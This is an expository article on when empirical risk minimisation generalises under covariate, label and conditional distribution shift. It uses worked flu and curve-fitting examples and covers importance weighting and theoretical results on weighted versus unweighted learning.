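# Covariate, label and conditional shift, and when empirical risk minimisation generalises

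## What empirical risk minimisation assumes and how two datasets can differ

Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) is the basic method of supervised machine learning. Given a set of candidate models, it selects the one with the lowest average error on examples with known answers. ERM has a mathematical guarantee, which assumes that later cases come from the same distribution as the training examples. In practice they often come from a different one, for example because spammers change their wording, a disease becomes rarer, or a lender opens in a new country. Researchers call this dataset shift, or distribution shift.

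The labelled training data come from the source distribution, and people use the model on the target distribution. Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the relation between input and label stays the same. Under label shift, some classes become more common and others less so, but the distribution of inputs within each class stays the same. Under conditional shift, the relation between input and label changes. A model chosen by ERM can predict well or fail under any of these shifts, depending on the kind of shift, its size and the models the learner could choose from.

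### The guarantee, and the step that fails

*Understanding Machine Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, 2014) builds the theory from a loss function, which scores one prediction against one true label. In classification the usual choice is 0–1 loss, which is zero for a right answer and one for a wrong one. In regression it is often the squared difference between the prediction and the label. The risk of a model is its expected loss over the whole distribution, so under 0–1 loss it is the share of all cases that the model gets wrong. Computing the risk requires the whole distribution, which nobody has. The empirical risk is the average loss on the training sample, so it can be computed. Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) chooses the model with the lowest empirical risk from a fixed set of candidates, called the model class.

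The Bayes predictor for a distribution assigns each input its most probable label, and no classifier has a lower risk on that distribution. With two labels, it predicts "yes" whenever P(Y = yes | X) is at least one half. Its risk is still above zero when the same input sometimes has one label and sometimes the other, and the model class may not contain it. A model class is well-specified if it contains the true P(Y | X). For yes-or-no rules, which output no probabilities, the corresponding condition is that the class contains the Bayes predictor.

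If a model is fixed before looking at the data, its average loss on a large sample is probably close to its risk, which is its expected loss over the whole distribution. If the loss on each example lies between 0 and 1 and the n examples are drawn independently from that distribution, Hoeffding's inequality gives a probability of at most 2·exp(−2nε²) that the average loss differs from the risk by more than ε. With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the gap is below about 1.4 percentage points.

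This covers a model fixed in advance, but ERM uses the data to choose its model, and a large enough class will contain some model that fits any sample by luck. The textbook *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) gives the example of predicting from a student's ID number whether the student was born on an odd or an even day, with a model class that holds every possible mapping from IDs to "odd" or "even". From a sample of half the students, ERM finds a mapping with no errors on that sample. Its predictions for the other half are no better than guesses, so its true error is at least one quarter.

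The remedy is to ask for accuracy on all the candidates at once. If the class holds K models, the chance that even one of them has a gap above ε is at most K times the chance for a single model, that is, 2K·exp(−2nε²). Setting this equal to a tolerated failure probability δ and solving gives

ε = √( ln(2K/δ) / 2n ).

With K = 1,000 models, n = 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, ε is 0.023, so with 95% confidence all thousand empirical error rates lie within about 2.3 percentage points of the true ones. The formula depends on K only through its logarithm, which *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes as the penalty for searching over the class. A million models instead of a thousand would raise the 2.3 points to 3.0. The penalty can still be large for a finite class. Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David point out that all predictors that can be written as a C++ program of up to a billion bits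 form a finite class. By the same formula, estimating all their error rates to within ten points would take some 35 billion examples.

Let f be the model that ERM returns and g the model in the class with the lowest true error. The true error of f is at most its empirical error plus ε. Its empirical error is no higher than that of g, because ERM chose f, and the empirical error of g is at most its true error plus ε. The true error of f is therefore at most 2ε higher than that of g, or about 4.6 points in the example. This guarantee doesn't require any model in the class to be good, so f can be close to the best model and still have a high error. *Exact Lower Bounds for the Agnostic Probably-Approximately-Correct (PAC) Machine Learning Model* (2016) uses the standard name for the difference between the true errors of f and g, excess risk.

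Empirical risk minimisation assumes that the examples are independent draws and that new cases come from the same distribution as the examples. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* warns that its results are not valid without both assumptions. Its example is a language model trained on *The Wall Street Journal* and then used on Twitter, where the distribution is different. Ten thousand copies of one patient's record break the independence assumption and provide no more information than a single copy, whatever the formula gives for n = 10,000.

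When the target differs from the source, Hoeffding's inequality and the multiplication by K still hold for the source. But they start from the premise that the expected value of a model's loss on a training example is its risk on the cases that matter. This premise fails because that expected value is now the source risk, which differs from the target risk. Collecting more source data shrinks ε but doesn't bring the two risks closer together.

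ERM can still generalise when its guarantee no longer applies. Whether it does depends on how the two distributions differ.

### Two ways to split a distribution

The joint distribution of inputs and labels factors in two ways:

P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y|X) = P(Y) · P(X|Y).

The joint distribution of inputs and labels can be factorised in two ways. We can draw an input and then a label for it, p(x)p(y|x), or draw a class and then an example of that class, p(y)p(x|y). Both describe the same data equally well. Each shift is named according to which factor changes and which stays fixed.

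Covariate shift is a change in P(X) with P(Y|X) fixed. In the opening chapter of *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (edited by Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2009), Amos Storkey gives the example of predicting lung cancer five years ahead from smoking habits. A public smoking ban changes how many people smoke and how much, but not the risk to a person with given habits.

Label shift is a change in P(Y) while P(X|Y) stays fixed. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a section of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives the example of medical diagnosis, where a disease becomes more or less common but its symptoms stay the same.

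Conditional shift is a change in P(Y|X) that is not caused by a change in class frequencies alone. It can happen when the meaning of a label changes. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) describes a flu prognosis with the classes "remission" and "complications", where doctors later begin to count more outcomes as complications, so the correct labels change even though the patients are the same.

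The clause about class frequencies is needed because label shift normally changes P(Y|X) too. This follows from Bayes' rule, although *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) notes that it seems wrong at first, because the meaning of class membership hasn't changed. With two classes, the odds of "yes" given an input equal the odds of "yes" in the population, multiplied by how many times more often that input occurs among the yeses than among the noes. Label shift changes the population odds but not the multiplier, so the odds given the input change too. For example, someone with a cough is less likely to have flu in July than in January, even though flu produces coughs at the same rate in both months.

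Dive into Deep Learning notes an exception: covariate shift and label shift can hold at the same time when the input fully determines the label. This matters for image data. Suppose a model learns from handwritten digits 0 to 9 and then sees only 0s and 1s. The class frequencies have changed drastically, but if every image is clearly one digit, P(Y|X) is the same for every image that still occurs. This no longer holds if some digits are illegible, because the label probabilities for a scrawl that might be a 1 or a 7 depend on how common 7s are.

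Each kind of shift has more than one name. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* lists eight for label shift, including prior probability shift, target shift, class-prior change and global drift. Covariate shift is sometimes called population drift. The most common alternative name for conditional shift is concept shift, because some authors call the class probabilities given the input "the concept", as *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) explains. Other names for it are posterior drift, Y|X-shift and semantic shift. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) follows a 2012 proposal by Moreno-Torres and colleagues to call any change "dataset shift" and use narrower terms for specific kinds, but people who work on data streams commonly call any change "concept drift".

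*Domain Adaptation under Target and Conditional Shift* (2013) uses "conditional shift" for a change in P(X|Y) with P(Y) fixed, whereas the definition above refers to a change in P(Y|X). A change in P(X|Y) usually changes P(Y|X) as well, so many shifts fit both definitions, but not all.

### Coughs and flu

A small table shows what each shift does to a model. Of 1,000 people, 200 cough, and 120 of those have flu. Of the 800 who do not cough, 80 have flu. The only input is whether a person coughs, so there are four possible rules: predict flu only for people who cough, only for people who do not, for everyone, or for no one. The model class contains all four, so it includes the Bayes predictor for any distribution of coughs and flu.

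On the source, "cough means flu" misclassifies 160 of the 1,000 people (16%): the 80 who cough without flu and the 80 who have flu without a cough. "Never flu" misclassifies 20% and the other two rules do far worse, so ERM with enough data picks "cough means flu". We then apply the same model to three different targets of 1,000 people each.

| | Cough, flu | Cough, no flu | No cough, flu | No cough, no flu | Error of "cough means flu" | Lowest error of any rule |
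|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | 120 | 80 | 80 | 720 | 16% | 16% |
| Covariate shift | 300 | 200 | 50 | 450 | 25% | 25% |
| Label shift | 30 | 95 | 20 | 855 | 11.5% | 5% (never flu) |
| Conditional shift | 60 | 140 | 160 | 640 | 30% | 22% (never flu) |

In the covariate-shift target, half the people cough. A cougher still has flu with probability 0.6 and a non-cougher with probability 0.1. The error rises from 16% to 25% because there are more coughers, who are harder to classify, and no other rule would do better.

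In the label-shift target, flu has fallen from 20% of the population to 5%, but 60% of people with flu and 10% of everyone else still cough. The error drops to 11.5%. However, only 30 in 125 people who cough (24%) now have flu, so always answering "no flu" would be wrong in only 5% of cases.

In the conditional-shift target, the share of coughers is the same as in the source, but P(flu | cough) has become 0.3 and P(flu | no cough) has become 0.2. The rule is now wrong 30% of the time, while always predicting "no flu" would be wrong 22% of the time.

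Change in accuracy is a poor guide to whether ERM has failed. Accuracy falls by nine points in the covariate-shift case, where ERM's choice is still the best one, and rises in the label-shift case, where that choice has become a bad one. Target regret is a better measure of failure. It is a model's excess risk on the target, or its error there minus the lowest error that any model in the same class achieves there. In the table, target regret is zero under covariate shift, 6.5 points under label shift and 8 points under conditional shift. ERM transfers when the model it picks on the source has near-zero target regret, regardless of how that model's accuracy changes.

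A little algebra shows where regret comes from. Let f be ERM's choice, let g be the best model on the target, and write d(h) for the change in a model h's error between source and target. Then

target regret of f = (source error of f − source error of g) + (d(f) − d(g)).

The guarantee still holds on the source, so f is at most 2ε worse than g there. Any regret beyond 2ε on the target must come from d(f) − d(g), the change in f's error minus the change in g's. In the label-shift row, "cough means flu" was 4 points better than "never flu" on the source. The move cut the error of "cough means flu" by 4.5 points and that of "never flu" by 15, a difference of 10.5, so "never flu" was 6.5 points better on the target. A shift that added ten points to every model's error would lower accuracy by ten points but add no regret.

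In *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, a survey of methods for coping with shift, Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025) state without qualification that a model trained with ERM will perform poorly when source and target differ. If "poorly" means worse than some available alternative, the covariate-shift row is a counterexample. If it means less accurately than before, the label-shift row is a counterexample instead. They are right that the empirical risk no longer reflects the true risk, but it does not follow that another model would have been a better choice.

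Label shift and conditional shift don't always cause regret either. A cough is six times as common among people with flu as among the rest, so "cough means flu" beats "never flu" whenever the odds of flu in the population exceed one to six. Flu could fall from 20% to 15% and the rule would still be the best of the four. Conditional shift can even reduce the error. If P(flu | cough) rose to 0.9 and nothing else changed, the error would fall to 10% and the rule would remain optimal. The best yes-or-no rule depends only on whether the probability of flu, with and without a cough, is above or below one half. Matthias Hein, in the same volume as Storkey, works out when the training and test distributions have the same Bayes classifier if a biased selection process produced the training data.

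0–1 loss depends only on the yes-or-no decision, so it doesn't penalise a wrong probability when the decision is right. At 15% prevalence, a cougher has flu with probability 0.51. A model that still reports the source figure of 0.60 makes the right decision but overstates the probability of flu.

In practice, target labels are usually missing, which makes the table hard to interpret. Coughs make up 20% of the conditional-shift target, exactly as in the source, so counting them does not reveal that the error has nearly doubled. *Dive into Deep Learning* gives the extreme example of every "cat" becoming a "dog" overnight while the pictures stay the same, a change that no number of unlabelled pictures could reveal. *An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* concludes that adapting to concept shift requires labelled target data, because estimating how labels depend on inputs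 requires seeing the two together.

Even when the inputs visibly change, the best decision can depend on which factor we assume has stayed fixed. In the label-shift target, 12.5% of people cough and "never flu" is the best rule. Covariate shift could produce the same figure, with 125 coughers per 1,000 people, 75 of whom have flu. "Cough means flu" would then still be the best rule, with 13.75% error against 16.25% for "never flu".

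If both datasets have labels, one can do better by dividing each target count by the source count in the same column. The result is the importance weight, which some correction methods use to reweight training examples. Under covariate shift, the weight depends only on the input, so it is 2.5 for everyone with a cough and 0.625 for everyone without one, whether or not they have flu. Under label shift, it depends only on the label, so it is 0.25 for everyone with flu and about 1.19 for everyone without. The two shifts cannot both hold in the flu example, because a weight that depended only on coughing and also only on flu would be the same in all four columns, which would mean there was no shift.

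Covariate and label shift can happen together. For example, flu might become rarer while a clinic also starts to attract more coughers. *Factorizable Joint Shift Revisited* (Tasche, 2026) analyses the family of shifts in which the weight is a factor for the input times a factor for the label. It shows that any sequence of covariate and label shifts belongs to this family, and that every member of the family can be read as one label shift followed by one covariate shift. The conditional-shift row is outside the family because no pair of factors reproduces its weights of 0.5, 1.75, 2 and 0.89.

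### Which factor is likely to stay fixed

Knowing how the data arise can sometimes settle which shift has occurred when counts of inputs cannot. In *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) consider a cause, an effect, and the mechanism P(effect | cause) that produces the effect from the cause. They assume that the mechanism is independent of the distribution of the cause, meaning that knowing one reveals nothing about the other, and a change in one is no reason to expect a simultaneous change in the other. This is plausible for a mechanism of nature that operates in the same way whatever its input. The assumption does not carry over to the reverse conditional, P(cause | effect), because by Bayes' rule that depends on both the mechanism and the distribution of the cause.

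In causal prediction, the inputs cause the label. P(X) then describes the cause and P(Y|X) describes the mechanism, so it is natural to expect covariate shift, where P(X) changes but P(Y|X) does not. Predicting lung cancer from earlier smoking fits this pattern. The paper's own example is predicting how a cell will splice a genome sequence. The sequences differ between species, but the basic splicing machinery may have stayed the same as species evolved.

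In anticausal prediction, the label causes the inputs. The authors consider this ubiquitous in machine learning. For example, a person's intention to write a 7 drives the hand, which produces the image that a classifier later reads. Here P(X|Y) is the mechanism, so a change in the frequency of sevens should not change what a seven looks like, and we would expect label shift. Predicting flu from coughing is also anticausal, since flu causes coughs, so we should expect label shift when the flu season ends.

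Storkey points out that a model fitted directly to P(Y|X), as most classifiers are, can work well while the data distribution stays the same, even if the inputs do not cause the label. After a shift, that earlier success is no evidence that the learned relation still holds.

The guide can fail, probably most often because of how people collect data. Suppose a clinic recruits equal numbers of coughers and non-coughers. It selects on the input, so P(flu | cough) stays at 0.6 and the result is the covariate-shift row of the table, even though flu still causes coughs. If a researcher studying smoking and lung cancer enrols equal numbers of patients and healthy people, the selection is on the label, which produces label shift in a causal problem. Storkey notes that practitioners do this on purpose when one class is rare, discarding examples of the common class to balance the training set. If selection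 depends on both input and label, P(label | input) and P(input | label) may both change.

Inputs often include both causes and effects of the label, in which case the problem as a whole is neither causal nor anticausal. For example, a model that predicts flu from vaccination status and coughing uses one cause of flu and one effect of it. *Semi-Generative Modelling* (2018) covers this case, but has to assume that the user already knows which inputs are causes and which are effects.

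Hidden common causes create similar problems, and Schölkopf and colleagues assume there are none. If smoking made people cough more and also catch flu more easily, a town with fewer smokers would differ from the source in the share of people who cough, the share who have flu, and the probability of each given the other. Including smoking as an input might restore a stable relation. Whether covariate shift holds therefore depends on the set of inputs. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) examines whether it still holds when that set carries less information, which is not guaranteed in general.

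Sometimes it is unclear whether the input causes the label or the label causes the input. Schölkopf and colleagues treat a digit's label as the writer's intention, which precedes the image. But if the label is whatever an annotator typed after looking at the image, the image came first. Dive into Deep Learning calls covariate shift the natural assumption when inputs cause labels, and illustrates it with a classifier that learns from photographs of cats and dogs and then has to label cartoons. *On Causality in Domain Adaptation and Semi-Supervised Learning* (2022) examines data that fit a causal and an anticausal model equally well, and finds that the choice between them depends on how the models are parametrised, how many samples there are and which shift occurs.

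The independence of mechanism and cause also doesn't guarantee that the mechanism stays the same across datasets. Predicting flu (Y) from coughing (X) is an anticausal problem because flu causes coughing, but a new strain that produces fewer coughs would still change P(X|Y). Under the independence assumption, flu becoming rarer is not itself a reason to expect such a change.

Schölkopf and colleagues caution that even when the causal reading is right and P(Y|X) has stayed the same, the rule for predicting Y may still need adapting to the new inputs. Training on finite data may select a simple function that fits well where source inputs are dense but badly where target inputs are dense. This can happen whenever the model class is too narrow to contain the true relation. The four flu rules together cover every possibility, so they avoid the problem once the sample has enough coughers and non-coughers.

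## Covariate shift: fitting a line to a curve

ERM had zero regret under covariate shift in the flu example because the four rules covered every possibility. With a narrower class, ERM has to fit some inputs less well to fit others better, and the trade-off that works well on the source may work badly on the target.

Suppose that y = x² exactly and that x is 0, 1 or 2. Low values of x are common in the source and high values are common in the target. The loss is squared error and the model class contains every straight line.

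| | x = 0 | x = 1 | x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True y | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Source probability | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Target probability | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Prediction of the best line for the source | −0.21 | 1.42 | 3.05 |
| Prediction of the best line for the target | −0.95 | 1.42 | 3.79 |
| Importance weight (target ÷ source probability) | 0.22 | 1 | 4.5 |

With unlimited source data, ERM fits the line 1.63x − 0.21. Its mean squared error is 0.19 on the source and 0.49 on the target. More than four fifths of the target error comes from x = 2, where the line is almost one unit too low. The best line for the target, 2.37x − 0.95, has a target error of 0.19, so ERM's target regret is 0.30.

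If the class instead contains every quadratic, ERM finds y = x² from the same source data, and its error is zero on both distributions.

The reason is that squared error can be minimised separately at each input. At a given x, the expected squared error of a prediction is the variance of Y at that x plus the squared distance between the prediction and the mean of Y. The mean is therefore the best prediction at every x, however often that x occurs. The input frequencies matter only to a class that must accept more error at one input to have less at another, as the lines do. Feng and Tian (2024), in *Lecture 3*, make the same argument for models that output probabilities, with negative log-likelihood as the loss. At each x, the true distribution has the lowest expected loss, so the true parameters minimise the risk under any distribution of inputs.

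ERM transfers from source to target under three conditions. P(Y|X) must be the same in both. The hypothesis class must be well-specified, which for squared error only requires it to contain the mean of Y given X. The source data must determine the function in the region where the target inputs lie.

Removing x = 2 from the source shows why the last condition is needed. Every quadratic of the form ax² + (1 − a)x passes through the two remaining points, and its value at x = 2 is 2 + 2a, which can be any number. The class is still well-specified, but these curves all fit the source equally well, so ERM may not choose a = 1. If the class contains only the curves bx², the point at x = 1 is enough to determine that b = 1, and ERM predicts correctly at x = 2 without an example there. So the source need not cover the target if the class is small enough and contains the true function.

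A good fit on the source does not show that the class is well-specified. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) calls a class well-specified if it contains a function that agrees with the true function at almost every input of both distributions. If the true function is y = x² and x = 2 is missing from the source, the line y = x fits the source perfectly, since 0² = 0 and 1² = 1. On the target, x = 2 appears nearly half the time and the line predicts 2 instead of 4, so its mean squared error is 1.8.

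### Weighting the examples

If the class has to stay narrow, one can change what ERM minimises. Write p(x) and q(x) for the source and target probabilities of an input, and L(x) for a model's expected loss at that input. Under covariate shift L(x) is the same in both distributions, because P(Y|X) is. The target risk is then

Σ q(x) L(x) = Σ p(x) · [q(x)/p(x)] · L(x).

The right-hand side is the source average of the loss multiplied by the importance weight w(x) = q(x)/p(x). Importance-weighted ERM minimises the average of w(xᵢ) times the loss on example i. For any fixed model, the expected value of this average is the target risk. If P(Y|X) had also changed, the weighted average would estimate the risk on target inputs labelled according to the source's P(Y|X), a combination that matches neither the source nor the target distribution.

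In a source sample of 100 that exactly matches the table's proportions, 45 examples have x = 0, 45 have x = 1 and 10 have x = 2. Multiplying by the weights changes these counts to 10, 45 and 45, which are the target's proportions. Weighted least squares therefore returns the target's best line, and the regret falls from 0.30 to zero.

The price is variance. Ten examples now carry 45% of the total weight, so any noise in their labels has a large effect on the line. The usual measure of this is the effective sample size,

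(Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²,

which is the number of equally weighted examples whose average would be as precise, if all examples are equally noisy. Here it is 100² / 249.7, or about 40. Weighting removes the bias but leaves only 40% of the data, in effect.

In large samples, the fraction that remains is one divided by the source average of w². *Optimally tackling covariate shift in RKHS-based nonparametric regression* (Ma, Pathak and Wainwright, 2022) shows that, for a model with D free parameters, a version of weighted regression has an error of order V²D/n, up to logarithmic factors, where V² is an upper bound on that average. This is roughly the error expected from n/V² examples without shift.

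The largest weight can be a misleading guide to how much weighting reduces the effective sample size. Ma and colleagues consider a normal source with variance 0.9 and a normal target with variance 1. The weight grows without limit far from the centre, but inputs there are so rare that the effective sample size is still over 99% of the actual one. If the source variance were half the target's or less, the average of w² would be infinite.

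Weighting for irrelevant inputs can greatly reduce the effective sample size. Suppose each example also has a colour, unrelated to x or y, that is red in 90% of source cases and 10% of target cases. Weights that correct for both x and colour leave an effective sample size of about 5% of the source sample, compared with 40% for weights that correct for x alone, and both lead to the same line in the long run. *Latent-Space Importance Weighting under Covariate Shift* (2026) develops this idea for representations (functions of the input) that keep everything the label depends on. Weights computed on such a representation leave the best target model unchanged and, under a condition on the variances, give a lower expected target risk in large samples. In practice, the representation is hard to find, and errors in choosing it carry over into the final model.

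One compromise is to flatten the weights. *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting* (2024) describes raising each weight to a power between 0 and 1, where 0 gives ordinary ERM and 1 gives full weighting. A power of one half turns the weights in the example into 0.47, 1 and 2.12. Fitting the line with these weights gives a target error of 0.25, which removes about four fifths of the regret, and the effective sample size is 76% instead of 40%. Ma and colleagues instead cap the weights at a limit that rises with the sample size.

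Choosing the power requires an estimate of target error. Ordinary cross-validation, which tests a model on held-out source examples, estimates source error, so it would favour no weighting. The survey therefore covers importance-weighted cross-validation, which multiplies the held-out losses by the weights. This estimate has the same variance problem as the training objective.

### Estimating the weights

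So far the weights have come from known probabilities. In practice both input distributions are unknown, and the learner has labelled source examples and unlabelled target inputs. A common way to get the weights from these is to train a classifier to tell the two sets of inputs apart, as Adil and Błasiok (2025), in *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift*, explain. Mix equal numbers of source and target inputs, label them 0 and 1, and fit a model such as logistic regression that outputs the probability c(x) that an input came from the target. The best possible classifier outputs q(x)/(p(x) + q(x)), so

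w(x) = c(x) / (1 − c(x)).

In the example, 45 of every 55 inputs with x = 2 in the mixture come from the target, so the classifier outputs 0.82, and 0.82/0.18 gives the weight of 4.5. If the two sets differ in size, the weight is this ratio multiplied by the number of source inputs divided by the number of target inputs.

The classifier's probabilities have to be accurate, which is a stricter requirement than sorting inputs correctly. An output of 0.90 instead of 0.82 would roughly double the weight, to 9. Errors near 1 have a larger effect, since outputs of 0.99 and 0.999 give weights of 99 and 999. For a bounded loss, Feng and Tian show that the target risk of weighted ERM exceeds the best in the class by at most the ordinary sampling error plus a term proportional to the average absolute error of the weights.

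One could also estimate p and q separately and divide. Feng and Tian list reasons to avoid this. Where p is small, a small error in p causes a large error in the ratio. Two jagged densities in many dimensions may also have a smooth ratio that depends on only one dimension, so estimating each density in full wastes effort. Adil and Błasiok prove that the separate approach can still work. If the true ratio rarely exceeds some bound B, it is enough to learn the target density to accuracy ε and the source density to accuracy ε/B, and to discard examples whose estimated ratio is above a threshold.

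Their results are about estimating the target average of one unknown bounded function, which is a simpler problem than ERM. The target risk of a single fixed model is such an average, but ERM has to compare many models at once. They write that, even for this simpler problem, no one had analysed logistic-regression weights from start to finish. They do so for source and target distributions from the same exponential family, such as the normal or Poisson family. Their bound on the number of samples grows as B⁴Dε⁻⁸, where D is the number of parameters of the family and B now measures the distance between the distributions. Halving the tolerated error multiplies this bound by 256, so it shows that the method works in principle but is little help in estimating how much data the method needs in practice.

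Kernel mean matching, a popular weighting method, chooses weights that make the average features of the source match those of the target. Its standard guarantee needs about (MB/ε)² labelled examples, where M measures the complexity of the unknown function. Adil and Błasiok point out that one can get the same guarantee without weighting, from about the same number of examples, by fitting a model to the source data and averaging its predictions over the target inputs. This comparison assumes that the model class contains the unknown function.

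No estimation method can make up for missing overlap. If some target inputs never occur in the source, their weight is infinite, and there is no source example to attach it to. Adil and Błasiok note that when the two distributions share no inputs, nobody can estimate the target average, even knowing both densities exactly. The classifier then separates the two sets perfectly and gives every source example a probability near 0 of coming from the target. All the weights are therefore close to zero, and the differences between them are mostly noise. Near-perfect separation is thus a warning that weighting will fail.

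Recent methods are designed to handle large ratios. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* (2026) estimates ratios that have no upper limit and uses them in weighted training. Yamamoto and Wainwright (2026), in *TILT*, avoid estimating the ratio. They fit the sum of two functions, f + b, to the labelled source data, add a penalty of λ times the average of b² on the target inputs, and keep only f. Where source inputs are common and target inputs are rare, b can compensate for errors in f, so f can fit the other regions more closely. With unlimited data and no restriction on b, this amounts to minimising the squared error of f on the target, weighted at each x by p/(p + λq), which always lies between 0 and 1.

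In the line example, λ = 1 gives a target error of 0.26 and λ = 0.1 gives 0.192, close to the optimum of 0.189. Yamamoto and Wainwright also report better target performance than source-only training on a shifted version of CIFAR-100, a benchmark of small photographs in 100 classes. They stress that their helper function stays bounded even when source and target do not overlap. But the factor is zero wherever p is zero, so errors in the region that the source does not cover add nothing to the objective.

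### When the model is right

The classic result on when to weight is from Shimodaira (2000), in *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*. He studied maximum likelihood, which chooses the parameters that make the observed labels most probable. This is ERM with the negative log-likelihood as the loss, and it is the same as least squares when the noise is normally distributed with constant variance. He showed that with unlimited data, the best weight is the ratio q/p if the model is misspecified and equal weights if it is correct. For moderate samples the best choice lies in between, and he proposed a criterion for selecting it.

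This left open whether equal weights are also best with limited data, and whether some method other than weighting could beat them. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, answer both questions for well-specified models with a fixed number of parameters. Once the sample is large enough, the excess risk of unweighted maximum likelihood on the target is at most of order

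Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹) / n,

up to a logarithmic factor. They also prove a lower bound of order Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹)/n on the worst-case excess risk of any method that learns from source labels. Unweighted maximum likelihood is therefore minimax optimal up to such factors, meaning that no method has a substantially better worst case.

I_S and I_T are the Fisher information matrices of the source and the target. Fisher information measures how sharply the expected loss rises as the parameters move away from their true values. The variance of the estimates is approximately I_S⁻¹/n, so the estimates are more precise when the loss rises sharply on the source. I_T determines how much a given error in the parameters raises the loss on the target. The trace Tr adds up the diagonal entries of the product, so it sums these increases.

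Suppose a linear model predicts the price of a flat from its floor area and the age of the building. Both features have mean zero and are uncorrelated, and the noise has variance 1, so the Fisher information for each coefficient is the variance of its feature. Floor area has variance 1 in both cities, but the source city was built almost all at once, so age has variance 0.1 there and 1 in the target city. With n source flats, the estimated coefficient of area has variance 1/n and that of age 10/n. On the target both features have variance 1, so the extra squared error is 1/n + 10/n = 11/n. Training on n target flats would give 2/n, so 5,500 source flats are needed to match the error from 1,000 target flats.

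In the opposite direction, from the varied city to the uniform one, the sum is 1/n + 0.1/n = 1.1/n. This is better than the 2/n from training in the uniform city, because data from the varied city give a more precise estimate of the effect of age. If every building in the source had the same age, I_S would have no inverse and the age coefficient could not be estimated from the data.

The theorem applies even when the importance weights are unbounded. Ge and colleagues work out the case of linear regression where the source inputs are standard normal in d dimensions and the target inputs have the same distribution shifted by a distance a. The trace is then a² + d. With d = 10 and a = 3 it is 19 instead of 10, so unweighted ERM needs about twice as much data as it would without the shift. Weighting would divide the effective sample size by about 8,100, because the average of w² is e⁹.

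Weighting can also increase the error in milder cases. If the probabilities are the same as in the line example but the true relation is a straight line plus noise with variance σ², the paper's two bounds give an excess error of about 3.15σ²/n for ordinary least squares and 4.72σ²/n for the weighted version. Weighting would therefore need about 50% more data to do equally well.

Ge and colleagues confirm that when the model is misspecified, unweighted maximum likelihood can converge to the wrong answer while the weighted version converges to the right one, as when fitting a line to a curve. Their guarantee for the weighted version requires bounded weights. They also show that the weighted version is minimax optimal in at least one misspecified case. This result is much weaker than their result for well-specified models, because it holds only for distributions and model classes they chose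 for the purpose.

"No substantially better" leaves room for improvement by a constant factor. Lei, Hu and Lee (2021), in *Near-Optimal Linear Regression under Distribution Shift*, derive the best estimator that is linear in the labels. It shrinks coefficients according to how much they matter on the target. Ridge regression, the standard shrinkage method, uses only how much each feature varies in the source.

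### Classes without a fixed number of parameters

Nonparametric methods assume that the true function is smooth but don't limit it to a formula with a fixed number of parameters. A source example affects their predictions only at nearby inputs, so they depend more than parametric methods do on having source data close to the target inputs.

Kpotufe and Martinet (2018), in *Marginal Singularity, and the Benefits of Labels in Covariate-Shift*, measure this dependence for classification. They take a small ball of radius r around a typical target input and divide the share of target inputs in it by the share of source inputs. If this ratio grows no faster than r^−γ as the ball shrinks, the pair of distributions has transfer exponent γ. Bounded importance weights give γ = 0, and target inputs outside the source's range give γ = ∞. An intermediate case is a target uniform on [−1, 1] with a source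 whose density falls to zero at the centre in proportion to |x|^γ.

The exponent γ determines how useful source labels are compared with target labels. With one input and a label probability that changes at a limited rate, n source labels are about as useful as n target labels when γ = 0, but only about as useful as √n target labels when γ = 3. Ignoring constants, 10,000 source labels are then about as useful as 100 target labels.

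Ordinary k-nearest neighbours, which classifies an input by a vote among the k closest labelled examples, attains Kpotufe and Martinet's optimal rate without importance weights. Their lower bound also holds for methods that are given both input distributions exactly, so knowing the true weights would not improve the rate. Their result therefore doesn't show that unweighted learning is a mistake, although it is sometimes contrasted with that of Ge and colleagues.

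Ma and colleagues' result is a more serious challenge. They study kernel regression, where rougher functions have larger norms. One way to fit such a model is to minimise the average squared error over all functions with norm at most 1. When the true function has norm 1, this is plain ERM over a well-specified class. Kernel ridge regression instead adds a penalty of λ times the squared norm to the average error, with no hard limit on the norm.

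Without covariate shift, unweighted ridge regression and plain ERM both achieve the best possible rate. When the largest importance weight is B, ridge regression still does so if λ is made smaller as B grows. For one standard family of kernels, its worst-case error is of order (B/n)^(2/3), up to a logarithmic factor. However, there are cases where plain ERM has an error of at least order B³/n². If B grows as n^(2/3), this lower bound stays constant as n grows, while the error of ridge regression still goes to zero.

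The hard limit causes the failure. ERM picks the function within the limit that best fits the source data, and this function can be far from the truth where source inputs are rare. Without shift, restricting the search to a convex set that contains the truth never hurts. In Ma and colleagues' simulations, ridge regression found functions whose norm rose well above 1 as B grew, so it did better by allowing functions rougher than the true one.

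The two papers are compatible. Ge and colleagues fix the number of parameters and the two distributions, then let the sample grow until every parameter is well determined. Ma and colleagues allow infinitely many parameters and consider the worst pair of distributions for each sample size, so the shift can become more severe as the sample grows. For a class with D parameters, their rate for unweighted ridge regression is of order BD/n, which is consistent with Ge and colleagues' result because Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹) is at most BD.

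The proven failure of plain ERM also requires a severe shift. The lower bound B³/n² exceeds the optimal (B/n)^(2/3) only if B is larger than about n^(4/7). With 10,000 examples, and ignoring constants and logarithms, some inputs must be nearly 200 times as common in the target as in the source. Below that level, the theorem does not show that plain ERM is worse than optimal.

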